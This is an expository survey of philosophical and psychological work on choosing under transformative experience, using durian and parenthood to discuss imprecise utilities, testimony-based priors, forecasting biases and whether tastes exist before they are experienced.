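Suppose that at the ice-cream counter vanilla is worth 2 on every function, while durian is worth anything from −8 to 10. Vanilla is best on the functions that score durian below 2 and durian is best on those that score it above 2, so both are admissible and the visitor may order either. The theory still rules out some orders. If the counter also sells strawberry, which she values at 1, she should not order it, because vanilla beats it on every function. If she valued vanilla at 12, she should not order durian.

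Redescription could use the same range of numbers, but the visitor would then suppose that one of them was her true utility and average over her uncertainty about which. On Levi's approach, she has not settled on a utility and takes no average. She is also not indifferent between the two flavours. If she were, adding a free topping worth half a point to the vanilla would make her choose it. On Levi's approach, the topping raises vanilla to 2.5, but durian remains admissible.

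This permits neophobia without requiring it, so the curious visitor is as rational as the cautious one. Levi allowed a further test to choose among admissible options, such as comparing their worst outcomes. Vanilla is worth 2 whatever happens and durian might be worth −8, so a visitor who applies this test will order vanilla.

This much permission could leave her worse off. Suppose she has vanilla with the topping, worth 2.5. She may exchange it for durian, and then exchange the durian for plain vanilla. Each exchange is permissible, but she ends up losing the topping and getting nothing in return. She can protect herself by remembering what she gave up, but the rule that either flavour is admissible doesn't require her to.

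For parenthood, the range of utilities would be much wider. If Paul is right that the woman can't reasonably limit that range at all, then having a child and not having one are both admissible, even when everything else she knows favours one of them. Paul draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that ordinary rationality arguably permits neither choice. The view that both are admissible is easier to accept, since the woman has to do one or the other. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, lists Collins among the philosophers who deny that Paul's problem is insurmountable.

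Some people are drawn to the unknown instead. Randell argues that risk can be part of what makes an activity valuable. Mountaineers would not value climbing in the same way without the danger, and a teacher may take pride in having stayed committed to her students when she could have become as jaded as her colleagues. If a chance can matter in itself, apart from the outcomes it might lead to, then the value of trying durian is not simply an average of the values of liking it and hating it. Expected utility theory would then misdescribe people who seek out new experiences as well as those who fear them.

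### Whether only an unusual chooser has the problem

In *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, Villiger (2024) traces Paul's challenge to three assumptions: that the chooser consults real utilities when she deliberates, that subjective value is essential to her decision, and that she has to find that value by imagining herself in the outcome. Economists who treat preference as only a pattern of choices reject the first assumption, so they don't face the problem.

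Bykvist (2019) targets the other two in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*. He imagines a man who consults a crystal ball about fatherhood. It shows him how happy and wealthy he will be, how his career will go, how pleasant or unpleasant he will find being a father, and how happy the child will be. Most people would then feel able to decide. A man who still couldn't, because he hadn't learned exactly what fatherhood feels like, would be what Bykvist calls a texture fetishist. Bykvist thinks such people are rare and that rationality doesn't require anyone to become one.

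The crystal ball case raises a question about where subjective value comes from. If an experience is valuable to a person because she responds well to it, then to assign a value to being a vampire she needs to know only that she would like it, not what it is like. If she is unsure whether she would like it, she can weigh the possibilities, as with any ordinary uncertainty. Alternatively, the character of the experience might count in its own right, whether or not she likes it. Paul sometimes suggests this, for instance when she says that the intensity of durian's taste contributes to its value. Bykvist finds this hard to believe even of wine, since connoisseurs don't think that the best wine is the one with the most acid, sugar and tannin.

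In her 2019 replies, Paul defends the wish to know what a life is like by pointing to what people would give up to live it. A man blind from birth is offered an operation that would let him see. He could watch films and sunsets with his family, but he would probably get around less well, because he would lose skills he has spent his life developing. He wants to know what seeing is like so that he can judge whether it is worth the loss. If that is texture fetishism, she says, then so is any refusal to ignore human feelings. She adds that, given how human minds work, people often can't learn how they would respond to such a life without first learning what it is like.

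Paul's example makes the blind man's wish reasonable, but it doesn't show that he can't choose rationally unless he gets what he wants. If he learned from the crystal ball that he would miss his old skills badly for a year and then be glad of the operation, he would know a good deal about whether to have it. Her point that nobody has a crystal ball is more convincing. *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* (2015) tries to supply a substitute. It argues that what an experience is like for someone depends on facts she can find out beforehand, about the experience's other features and about herself. But Mary had all the scientific facts about colour and could not work out from them what red was like.

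According to Bykvist's review, Paul weakens her fourth premise in the afterword to her book. She suggests that only some features of an experience bear on its value, and that a person may have encountered these features before. A woman who has gone without sleep for weeks, or has loved and looked after someone vulnerable, may know enough to assign parenthood a rough value. *Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul's article, similarly argues that resemblances between old and new experiences give partial knowledge, which is often enough to assign probabilities.

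If this is right, parenthood could be easier to value in advance than durian, because parenthood has many parts and most adults have experienced some of them, whereas an entirely new flavour may have no familiar parts. This is a reply to Paul, who asks how anyone could accept that a first taste of Vegemite is epistemically transformative and deny that having a first child is. The changes in a parent's preferences are still a problem, and Paul remains sceptical about imagination. She says that people shouldn't tell a veteran that they know what fighting in Vietnam was like because they have seen a graphic film about the war.

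Villiger also reports a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, in which people predicted their feelings about transformative outcomes at least as accurately as their feelings about familiar ones. This result counts against treating transformative experiences as a special case, but it doesn't show that people predict either kind of feeling well.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul thinks people can still decide rationally if they change what they are deciding about. In her view, a prospective vampire should ask whether she wants to discover what being a vampire is like, pleasant or not, rather than whether she would enjoy it. Similarly, someone at breakfast in Thailand who likes pineapple but has never tasted durian can't choose by which taste she prefers, but she can order durian because she wants to find out what it tastes like.

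In larger choices, the agent would also discover her own new preferences. On this view, a woman can choose to have a child to find out who she will become, or choose to keep her present life and values without claiming to know what motherhood would have been like. Paul counts it as an advantage of her view that nobody can then tell a woman who declines that she has merely failed to see what is good for her. She may reasonably prefer to stay as she is, even if she would have been happier as a mother.

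Bykvist accepts the proposal for durian, as long as the fruit is safe and nothing else is at stake. He doubts that it suits large choices, because someone who said he had joined a war to find out how it felt to fight in one would usually sound frivolous and self-absorbed. *Choosing to be changed* raises a related objection, that a person who chooses only for the sake of discovery overlooks moral reasons and her practical identity, roughly the roles and commitments she lives by. Paul agrees in her replies that moral values should play a part, but says they often don't settle such personal choices.

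If the value of discovery lies in how it feels to discover something, the woman can't know that value before she makes the discovery either. She might extrapolate from earlier discoveries, but Bykvist found learning how Vegemite tastes quite unlike learning what it is like to be a parent. And if she may extrapolate from one discovery to another, it isn't clear why she may not extrapolate from familiar experiences to parenthood itself. Bykvist thinks it simpler to say that people are curious and often just want to know things, however the knowing feels. Curiosity is then one more thing the woman cares about, to weigh against the rest.

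But on Paul's own premises, curiosity may not be enough to settle the choice. Suppose the visitor values finding out about durian at 3. A durian scoop is then worth 3 plus whatever the taste is worth to her, and vanilla is still worth 2. If she doesn't know the value of the taste, she doesn't know the total. She can get an answer by leaving out the taste, but she cares about the taste. Paul says that the unknown value of an experience might outweigh the values a person does know, and Villiger reports the objection that Paul has never explained why it could not outweigh the value of discovery too.

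Paul's later replies partly answer the charge of frivolity. The philosopher Jenann Ismael, in *Experience Transformation and Imagination*, objects that such uncertainty is an ordinary part of life. Paul agrees and says people should embrace it. To her, choosing authentically means understanding that the choice may change them in ways they can't foresee. That makes discovery sound less like idle curiosity and more like a willingness to change. But it doesn't explain how a person should weigh that willingness against a career or the chance of being miserable.

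Discovery gives even less guidance to someone whose options are all new to her, as Villiger also notes in a survey. Paul says that such a person must choose to discover one kind of life over another. A school-leaver might be equally curious about what it is like to be a doctor and to be a soldier. To choose between them on Paul's terms, she would have to judge, before making either discovery, which one she would rather have made.

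## The view that other people's experience supplies the prior

The visitor at the durian stall has never eaten the fruit, but many people around her have, and she can ask them how they liked it. The philosophers Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa think that these people's answers, along with what she knows about her own tastes, can justify her in assigning a probability to liking it.

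*Expecting the Unexpected* grants Paul that nobody knows what durian tastes like before eating it, but argues that people can still estimate its value. Two people can have the same experience and value it differently, as when Mary prefers the taste of sugar to the taste of salt and her prison guard prefers salt. What an experience is like is therefore distinct from what it is worth to a particular person, and someone can have good evidence about its worth while knowing very little about what it is like. For example, most people have never spent a year in solitary confinement but have excellent reason to think they would hate it.

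They also think that Paul's argument, if it worked, would make the expected utility of almost every choice impossible to calculate. Suppose that Mary has escaped from her room and someone asks her on a date. There is a small chance that the date will eventually lead to her becoming a parent. Calculating expected utility requires a value for every possible outcome, so if Mary can't assign a value to parenthood, she can't work out whether to go on the date. Paul's later focus on high-stakes choices doesn't remove the difficulty, because even a date can lead to a high-stakes outcome.

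### Reports, behaviour and resemblance

Suppose a funfair has a Mystery Closet that offers an experience almost no customer has had before. Entry is free, and thousands have gone in and all say they greatly valued it. Mary doesn't know what happens inside, but she has plenty of reason to expect that she would be glad she went in. Reports about durian are more mixed. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa say that if half of those who eat it quite like the taste and half find it slightly nauseating, Mary should give each response a probability of one half.

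The three philosophers answer Paul's worry about authenticity much as Pettigrew and Bykvist do, but they add a distinction. A decision can be first-personal because the person imagines herself in the outcome, or because she aims at what she herself wants. They think only the aim matters to authenticity, and a person can pursue her own aims using evidence from others.

People also show how they feel without saying anything. A lifelong teetotaller can see that a laughing drunk is having a good time. Likewise, a dog chasing a gull along a beach with its tail wagging is plainly enjoying itself, although no human knows what the outing is like for a dog. At the stall, the visitor can watch people's faces as they take a bite and notice who comes back for a second piece. She may learn more from this than from what they say if some of them want to seem sophisticated.

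The visitor can also compare a new thing with familiar things that resemble it. If Mary reads that Vegemite is intensely salty and savoury, she knows it has something in common with soy sauce, parmesan and anchovies. If all of these have revolted her, Vegemite probably will too. These reports describe the taste without evaluating it, so she has to judge from her own past experience whether she would like it. Similarly, a childless kindergarten teacher who loves caring for children, and doesn't much mind the unpleasant tasks, has some grounds for thinking he would enjoy being a father.

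Paul replies that being around other people's children doesn't resemble parenthood closely enough to show someone what it would be like. That is probably true, but the teacher only needs to know whether he would value parenthood, not exactly what it would be like. It is harder to say how far his experience helps with that, because he goes home in the evening and has no evidence from the classroom about years of broken sleep or about loving one child more than all the others. The resemblance gives him a reason to expect that parenthood would be good for him, but much less evidence about how good it would be.

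### Predicting the taste of a yellow grape

Zimmerman and Ullman have formalised this kind of reasoning. In their example, a man at a street market finds a yellow object shaped like a grape. He has eaten green, red and purple grapes and liked them all, so he assumes that this is another grape, expects to like it, and eats it.

In the model, each food has a taste, a shape and a colour. The taste is a list of five yes-or-no entries, for sweet, sour, salty, bitter and umami, and the utility of a food is the sum of the utilities of its tastes. The foods are arranged in a tree, with grapes as a branch of fruit and fruit as a branch of food. Foods on the same branch tend to share a shape and a taste but may differ in colour. Zimmerman and Ullman gave a simulated agent experience of green grapes and green broccoli, then showed it something yellow and grape-shaped. The agent's best guess was that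 the object would taste like a green grape and have about the same utility.

The tree can grow at every level, so the agent can also conclude that an object is a new kind of fruit or a new kind of food altogether. Novelty can then carry a value of its own:

U(F) = u_taste(F) + u_new(F)

where F is the food and u_new is positive for someone who enjoys new things and negative for someone who avoids them. Collins would object that a fixed deduction for novelty misdescribes his neophobic visitor, who refuses to rely on any forecast. But for a curious person the extra term seems about right.

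The simulation shows that a coherent method of this kind exists, but it doesn't test whether people use the method or whether it predicts their tastes correctly. The method also works best for experiences that closely resemble familiar ones, where it is least needed. Durian is sweet like other fruit but smells rotten to many people, so the visitor can't be sure which branch of her tree to consult. Zimmerman and Ullman say that their model would struggle with a choice such as trading one of the senses for a new one, because nothing in a person's past is similar enough to it.

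### Turning reports into a probability

Suppose the visitor remembers ten unfamiliar foods that she has tried, of which she liked seven. She can summarise this record with a Beta distribution, a standard way of spreading probability over an unknown rate. If p is her chance of liking a new food, the distribution Beta(a, b) gives each value of p a density proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

and has a mean of a/(a + b). Each food she liked adds 1 to a, and each food she disliked adds 1 to b. Her record therefore gives Beta(7, 3), with a mean of 0.7.

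She then finds ten people with similar tastes who have eaten durian, and only three of them liked it. If she counts their verdicts exactly like her own, she adds 3 to a and 7 to b, which gives Beta(10, 10), with a mean of 0.5. (Some statisticians would start from Beta(1, 1), which treats every value of p as equally likely. Her estimate would then move from 8/12 to 11/22, which is also 0.5.) With the scores from the ice-cream counter, she should order durian if her probability is above about 0.56. She should therefore order durian if she uses only her own record, but vanilla if she includes the other ten verdicts.

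But there is no rule that each of the ten people must count as much as one of her own past foods. If each counts w times as much, the mean becomes

(7 + 3w) / (10 + 10w)

This is 0.7 if she ignores them, 0.57 if each counts half, 0.5 if each counts fully and 0.43 if each counts double. She should order vanilla if w exceeds about 0.57. Paul and her critics could agree on every report in Singapore and still disagree about what the visitor should order, because they disagree about w.

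Her tastes may differ from other people's, which favours giving their reports a low weight w, but none of the ten foods in her record was durian, which favours a high one. She needs both sources because her record shows how easy she is to please, while their reports show how pleasing durian is.

She can sometimes estimate the weight from past agreement. Suppose she and a friend have reached the same verdict on eight in ten of the foods they have both tried, and the friend dislikes durian. If the rate of agreement is the same for foods the visitor likes and foods she doesn't, her probability falls from 0.7 to

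(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37

A friend who agrees with her only half the time would leave it at 0.7. Many recommender systems automatically make a similar comparison between a user's past ratings and those of many strangers.

### Who tries and who is left to ask

Both halves of the visitor's evidence come from people who chose to try something. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2017) use an imagined consumer, Alice, to examine how this kind of selection affects a person's knowledge of her own tastes. Like Cyert and DeGroot's consumer, Alice learns a fixed utility function by consuming, but she never buys a food she believes she would dislike. Given enough time, she learns her true taste for every food she was willing to try, but if she wrongly rejected one at the start, she rejects it for life. One of the researchers had long assumed that she wouldn't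 like celeriac, but liked it very much when she finally tried it.

So the visitor has liked seven in ten of the foods she tried, but she tried only those that seemed promising. That rate may be too high for a fruit whose smell puts her off. But she may also be too pessimistic about the foods she has avoided, because she has never found out which of them she would have liked. Delaney and colleagues predict that as people gain experience, they will be less likely to choose something new, and more likely to be pleasantly surprised when they do.

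Selection matters even more for tastes that take practice. Suppose that a hundred people start eating chilli. Forty give up early. The other sixty get through the five unpleasant meals, and forty-five of them come to like it. A beginner who asks only those who persisted will hear that 75 per cent came to like chilli. On the earlier scores she should begin if her probability of coming to like it is above two thirds, so she begins. But nobody knows how many of the forty who gave up would have come to like it, so the true share could be anywhere from 45 per cent, if none would, to 85 per cent, if all would. She has to ask some of the people who stopped why they did, and they are usually harder to find.

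### How well people predict changes in their own tastes

Other people's reports would matter less if everyone could predict their own tastes accurately. Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*, asked people how much they would like something after repeated exposure, then gave it to them every day for a week. They used ice cream in a pilot study, plain yoghurt in the main one, and short pieces of music in both. Most often, people predicted they would like it less by the end, even in cases where their liking rose or their dislike faded. There was little or no correlation between the change each person predicted and the change that occurred.

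This error matters for acquired tastes because a person who dislikes a first bowl of plain yoghurt, and expects to dislike it more with every bowl, has no reason to keep eating it. But tastes in the experiment were also fairly stable, so someone's liking at the start was a reasonable guide to their liking a week later, even though people couldn't predict how it would change.

Rozin, Hanko and Durlach (2006), in *Self-prediction of hedonic trajectories for repeated use of body products and foods*, tested whether people get better with age at predicting how their liking for a product will change. They gave twenty undergraduates and twenty of their parents two foods and two body products, all fairly unfamiliar, to use for eight days. On the first day, participants rated how much they liked each product and predicted how much they would like it after seven daily uses. Most underestimated how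 much their liking would change. The parents did no better than the students, despite having at least twenty more years of experience with their own likes and dislikes. Participants who predicted well for one product did not tend to predict well for the others.

Rozin had expected the parents to do better. In *Paul Rozin* (2009), a short post for the British Psychological Society, he adds that he has taken home a pile of work every night for more than fifty years, always expecting to finish most of it, and has almost never finished even half. Five studies in *Misremembered Forecasts* suggest that experience may fail to help because people misremember what they predicted and so don't notice that they were wrong.

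The study by Rozin and colleagues also found no resemblance between parents and their children in how much they liked the products. If people who share genes and a household don't agree about a new food, it isn't clear whom the visitor should count as similar to her. With only twenty pairs, though, the sample was too small to settle this, because a correlation would have to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. The Finnish twin study of chilli, which was designed to look for shared tastes, did find an effect of genes.

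Loewenstein and Adler (1995), in *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, studied a change in preference that takes minutes. People tend to ask more money for an object once they own it than they would have paid for it, which economists call the endowment effect. Loewenstein and Adler showed university mugs to 69 students and asked about half of them to imagine owning one and predict the lowest price at which they would sell it. Everyone then received a mug and a real chance to sell it. At Carnegie Mellon University, the students who had made predictions expected to sell at $3.73 on average but then wanted $5.40. At the University of Pittsburgh, the figures were $3.27 and $4.56.

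In their second experiment, with 106 executives on a course, a wrong prediction could cost money. Half of them had to name a selling price before a coin toss decided whether they would get a mug, and that price was binding if they won. They named $4.16 on average. In the other group, people who already had a mug wanted $5.96 for it, and people without one valued getting it at $4.05. Loewenstein and Adler measured the bias as

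(s − s′) / (s − c)

where s is the owners' price, s′ is the predicted price and c is the value to people without a mug. A result of 0 means perfect prediction and 1 means no anticipation of the effect at all. Here it comes to 1.80/1.91, or 0.94.

The mug experiments show that people fail to foresee how owning something will affect them, but they provide little evidence about whether the visitor can foresee enjoying durian, because a selling price is not the same as a taste. Loewenstein and Adler mention an unpublished experiment in which people who received an object didn't rank it any higher among other objects than before, and became attached to it only when they had to give it up. The gap between buying and selling prices also often shrinks when people choose repeatedly, according to the evidence that Delaney and colleagues review.

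Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, collect evidence from several areas that people exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones. A simple model treats the forecast as a weighted average of the true future score and the present one, with weight α on the present. The chilli eater now scores a spicy meal at −2 and will score it at 3 once she has acquired the taste, so her forecast is 3(1 − α) − 2α, or 3 − 5α. If the first five of ten meals are unpleasant, she will begin only if she expects more than 2 from each of the other five. With any α above 0.2, she will therefore decline a taste worth acquiring, even if she knows for certain that she could acquire it.

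### One stranger's report against one's own imagination

Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, compared the visitor's two methods. Undergraduate women were about to have a five-minute speed date with a male student. According to Time, some of them saw the man's photograph and a short profile with details such as his height, home town and favourite song. Others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed a speed date with him. Each woman predicted her own enjoyment and later reported it. The women who had seen only the rating predicted more accurately. (The published sample is 25, while Time gives 33, perhaps because some of the women only supplied ratings.) A second experiment, in which 88 undergraduates predicted how they would feel about an evaluation by a peer, had the same result.

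Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports a gain in accuracy of 30 to 60 per cent and advises anyone considering an eight-day cruise to ask a stranger who has just got off the boat. Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) quotes a broader claim, that another person's enjoyment is a better guide than any knowledge of the experience itself. Two small experiments on undergraduates can't support a claim that broad. A photograph and a favourite song give little information about what a date will be like, and a longer description might have done better.

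The result also depends on how far people agree. If a share q of people like something, and nothing distinguishes the visitor from the rest, a random stranger's verdict will match hers with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If nine in ten people like a thing, the chance that a stranger's verdict on it matches the agent's own is 0.82. If people split evenly, the chance is 0.5, and the stranger's verdict is no evidence of what hers will be. Students on a speed date with the same charming or boring man probably react alike, but durian is notorious for dividing people, so before trying it she should ask many people and look for those who resemble her, instead of trusting the first one she meets. It may be even harder to learn from others how her liking will change, since Kahneman and Snell found that people differed widely in how much their liking changed, and even in whether it went up or down.

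The participants in Gilbert's experiments didn't believe that a stranger's rating would help them. They and independent judges expected the information about the event to produce better predictions. Walsh and Ayton's *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings* (2009) found a milder distrust in five studies where people predicted how a health condition would affect their happiness. People used reports from others who had the condition, and this improved their predictions. But they imagined that their own happiness would differ from other people's, and they gave the reports too little weight, especially when they also had a description of the condition. Increasing the number of people reporting didn't change this.

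In terms of the Beta calculation, people seem to set w too low, at least for health and speed dates. This is some evidence against trusting the visitor's feeling that the ten durian eaters are nothing like her. But she can't infer from it what w should be for durian, on which people differ more.

### Disputes about the forecasting research

Psychologists disagree about how bad people are at predicting their feelings. *Predicting Future Feelings* discusses systematic errors, but it starts by saying that most such predictions are reasonably accurate. People know they will feel bad if a lover rejects them and stressed in the first days of a new job. Experiments concentrate on cases where predictions go wrong, so they can make other predictions seem less accurate than they are.

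Many of the errors concern the impact bias, a tendency to overestimate how strongly, how often or for how long an event will affect one's emotions. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that part of this bias comes from how researchers ask their questions. For example, a student predicts how she will feel if she fails an exam. After she fails, the researcher asks how she feels in general, and her answer reflects her lunch and the weather as well as the exam. Her prediction looks much more accurate when researchers ask how she feels about the exam.

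Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected that Levine, Lench and colleagues had left out contrary studies, misclassified others and averaged conditions that were supposed to have opposite effects. Levine's group recoded the studies and replied that the pattern remained. Later field research in *Misestimation of Future Feelings*, which included students receiving midterm grades, separated the intensity of an emotion from its frequency and from general mood, because people's accuracy varies so much between studies.

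The criticism makes the visitor's forecast about durian look more reliable, because she wants to know how she will feel about the fruit while she is eating it, and people seem to answer that sort of question better. Someone choosing a career may want to know how happy she will be in general, in which case the error that Levine's group attributes to the procedure does affect her. She can still choose well if she is wrong about the level of happiness. If she predicts 90 for medicine and 60 for law but would feel 60 and 40, both forecasts are far too high, yet she picks the right career.

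Some findings have also failed to replicate. When people compare two options side by side, they may exaggerate how much the difference will matter once they have only one of them. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021), Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two experiments on this effect that Hsee and Zhang had published in 2004, and found mixed support. In the experiment that did not replicate, people who compared the options did not consistently overpredict the difference in happiness between copying and pasting 10 words and 25 words.

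None of this explains why people predicted poorly how their liking for yoghurt would change. Kahneman and Snell compared predicted and actual changes in liking for the yoghurt itself, so their result doesn't come from asking about general mood. It also doesn't come from people consistently predicting too high or too low, since that could have left a strong correlation. But both that experiment and Rozin's lasted about a week, which is too short to acquire a taste for opera.

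### Averages and individuals

Paul accepts that Mary may rely on testimony about the Mystery Closet and about durian, which is a simple case. But Paul objects that in many important cases, people value the same outcome very differently, and an average conceals this. If a hundred parents rate their lives at 7 out of 10 on average, nearly all of them may have said 7, or half may have said 10 and half 4.

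A visitor can still form a prior when people disagree about durian. If half of them like it and she knows nothing about which half she would join, she can treat both outcomes as equally likely. But she knows a good deal about herself, and those facts may support different predictions. To use invented figures, eight in ten people who love blue cheese might like durian, but only three in ten people who dislike strong smells. If she belongs to both groups and nobody has counted the people who do, neither figure gives her the probability that she will like it. As she adds more facts about herself, the group of people who match her will eventually contain only her.

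Actual testimony is also vaguer than these figures. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine Mary reading in a guidebook that many people consider durian a delicacy while a minority find it disgusting. A pen pal tells her that it is the king of fruits, and her guards say that it is nothing special. She doesn't know how many people the guidebook's writers asked, how large the majority was, or how much pleasure her pen pal means by "the king of fruits".

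The three philosophers compare her position to a puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste, and the puzzle is how confident an onlooker should be that the next object will be toothpaste. Some philosophers say that such evidence justifies only a range of probabilities. For the visitor, the range might be 0.4 to 0.7, and since her threshold of 0.56 lies inside it, her evidence doesn't settle what to order. Because Elga's puzzle arises even though everyone in it knows what toothpaste is like, they conclude that sparse and messy evidence is a general problem, which new experiences often happen to involve.

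They seem right about that, but their conclusion helps the visitor less than it helps decision theory. Even if Paul is wrong about why the prospective mother lacks a precise probability, she still lacks one. The reply does show that her position can improve. More reports, from people who resemble her in more ways, could narrow the range until it no longer includes the threshold, whereas on Paul's original argument no number of reports would be enough.

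### Witnesses who have changed

Paul doubts the testimony of people whom an experience has changed, as with the contented lobotomy patients. In Paul's example, a vegetarian neighbour who practised Buddhism and yoga became a vampire after being bitten against her will, and she now says that she loves it. Her report may be sincere and accurate, but it isn't clear that her former self would have been glad of the change.

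This hardly matters for durian, but with parenthood the witness's standards may differ in two ways. She may use a happiness scale differently. *Predicting Future Feelings* raises the possibility that having a child changes what people mean by their answers, so a parent's 7 and a childless friend's 7 may stand for different amounts of happiness. Or the witness may be happier by anyone's measure but care about things that don't matter to the prospective mother.

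Converts may also misremember what they used to be like, which weakens even the most persuasive testimony, "I was just like you, and now I love it." Loewenstein and Adler cite research in which people remembered their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they really were. A mother who now adores family life may remember wanting it more than she did, which makes her a poor judge of whether she was once like the woman asking. Records that people made before and after the change would be better evidence than converts' memories.

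*Expecting the Unexpected* concedes that standard decision theory doesn't say how much a person's future preferences should count. Zimmerman and Ullman treat this as a quantity to measure. They model someone choosing between remaining as she is and becoming a changed person, and score each future by

Σ_c P(c) × [(1 − α) × U_future(c) + α × U_now(c)]

where c runs over the circumstances she might find herself in, P(c) is the probability of each, given the person she becomes, U_future is that person's utility function and U_now is her present one. An artist who considers becoming a lawyer can foresee that she would enjoy dinners with other lawyers. If α is 0, she counts that enjoyment in full. If α is 1, she considers only how dull the dinners seem to her today. The formula has the same form as the weighted average for projection bias, but α now measures how much she cares about her present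 standards, so a high value needn't be a mistake.

They tested this on people recruited online, who imagined choosing between five minutes of petting a puppy and five minutes of mild electric shocks. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated the puppy at about 70 on average and the shocks at about −65. In one group of 79 people, 71 per cent said they would press a button that made the puppy 20 points more enjoyable. In another group of 64, 48 per cent said they would press a button that made them enjoy the shocks more than the puppy. The effects of both buttons would wear off after five minutes.

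An estimate of α follows from the second group. After pressing the button, the changed person would score the shocks at 90, while the present person scores them at −65. The two options are equally good when

90(1 − α) − 65α = 70

which gives an α of about 0.13. Since roughly half of the participants pressed the button, Zimmerman and Ullman put α at about 0.1. On this estimate people mostly side with their future selves. But an even mixture of people who ignore their present utilities and people who consider nothing else would produce the same split. And nearly three in ten people refused the button for the puppy, which only offered them more of something they already liked. One of them compared it to taking a drug. Some people evidently dislike any tampering with their preferences, whatever the change would be.

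Zimmerman and Ullman therefore added a term for how much the new person would differ from the present one, which can count for or against a change. In a further study, participants imagined a device that could make them happier but less intelligent, or more intelligent but less happy. Of 107 people, 54 chose to stay as they were, 30 chose more happiness and 23 chose more intelligence. The choices were hypothetical, and people might choose differently if the device were real. But the 77 who turned down more happiness had no doubt that the device could make them happier, since this was stated in the instructions. A prospective parent with perfect testimony about other parents' happiness could decline to have children for the same reasons.

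## The view that there is not yet a taste to know

Paul and her critics disagree about whether the visitor can assign a value to durian before she eats it, but they agree that a guess about its value to her would be right or wrong. The remaining view is that experience creates tastes, so at the stall she may not yet have a taste for her guess to be right or wrong about.

### Learning one's values from rewards

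An online essay on how people find out what they value starts from the way they talk. Someone says she thought she wanted a thing, then tried it and found it dull. She is reporting a mistaken belief about her own values, so she must have some picture of them. Facts about the world don't settle what anyone ought to want, so her evidence for that picture must include something else. The essay proposes reward, roughly the good or bad feeling that the brain produces in response to things. The brain uses reward as evidence about values, just as it uses other evidence about other facts, but reward isn't itself a value.

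In their example, a man eats escamoles, a dish of ant larvae, without knowing what they are. He enjoys them and concludes that they are good. Then someone tells him what he ate. He imagines squirming larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers his estimate of how good they are. Someone else tells him that escamoles are very healthy, and he raises his estimate again without any new feeling, because he already values health. Finally, he considers that his disgust may come from a built-in aversion to insects, and he discounts the feeling.

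The final step works like reasoning about a wet pavement, which is evidence of rain but is weaker evidence if the sprinkler was on. Suppose the man thinks there is a 0.5 chance that his values are against escamoles and, independently, a 0.3 chance that he has the built-in aversion. Either would disgust him, and nothing else would. When he feels disgust, the chance that his values are against escamoles rises to 0.5/0.65, or about 0.77. If he then becomes certain that he has the aversion, it drops back to 0.5, because he would have felt the disgust anyway.

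A commenter who had never eaten escamoles found this very strange. He wrote that if he tried them, he would discover what they are like to eat, but whether he had always liked them would be an empty question, like whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it. He thought that a teenager who outgrows an ideal has changed, as wine maturing in a barrel becomes something it was not before.

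The commenter was responding to one of the essay's writers, who had told another reader that the claim was only about how brains model the world. The writer imagined a reasoner built to believe it lives in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. If the reasoner were connected to a webcam instead, it would still try to learn the positions of the grid's moving patterns, although there were none. People may likewise reason as though they had values to learn about, whether or not they do.

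By the writer's own explanation, the brain would reason this way even if there were no existing taste to discover, so a woman's sense of having discovered that she likes durian is no evidence that she had the taste before. Ordinary speech doesn't settle the matter either. As another commenter observed, people also say that they used to care deeply about something and now care less, without suggesting that they were ever wrong.

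The follow-up post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, argues that values are real in a weaker sense. It describes a "squirgle", an unfamiliar object that exists only as computer-generated video on a television. A viewer can still predict that a shiny spot on the squirgle will be there later, or notice a scratch on it for the first time. Values might similarly be a consistent pattern in someone's rewards. But it isn't always clear which rewards belong to the pattern. Suppose a woman who loves singing finds it meaningless while she is ill. She could say that the illness is interfering with her rewards, or that she values singing only when she is well. A commenter on the original essay pointed out that both descriptions fit everything she has felt, and that no further evidence could decide between them. The writer accepted that some uncertainty would always remain but thought it harmless,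 since even someone who knew the speed of every particle in a gas would be slightly unsure of its temperature. The uncertainty about the gas is tiny, though, while the two descriptions of the singer differ on whether she values singing when ill.

### A disposition to come to like it

Another commenter thought that the question about escamoles should be split into whether the man values them now and whether he is disposed to come to like them. He doesn't value them before he has eaten any. But he may already have a way of forming tastes that would lead him to like them if he ate them, just as glass is fragile before anyone drops it. This would hold in most normal circumstances, though not if a disease permanently damaged his taste buds.

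This middle answer preserves most of what an agent needs for planning. When the chilli eater asked how likely she was to come to like chilli after five meals, she was asking about a disposition of this kind. She can be right or wrong about that disposition today, even though she does not yet like chilli.

A disposition is still not a preference. A newborn baby may be disposed to enjoy dry wine at forty, but nobody would say that he prefers it. In *Preference Change*, a paper on the logic of revising preferences, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015) describe a woman who has never heard of turmeric and would rather eat fish than soup. She has a delicious soup, asks what is in it, and from then on prefers soup with turmeric to fish. They argue that nobody can want something she has no idea of, so the woman must have formed the preference when she discovered the spice. The new preference also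 reversed her old one for fish over soup, so it did more than fill a gap in her ranking.

They seem right that the preference was new. But she would presumably have enjoyed the same soup a year earlier, so her disposition to enjoy it was probably old. The durian visitor has at least heard of the fruit, so she can want to try it, and even have a hunch about it, before she has any settled liking for it.

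### When the order of experiences decides

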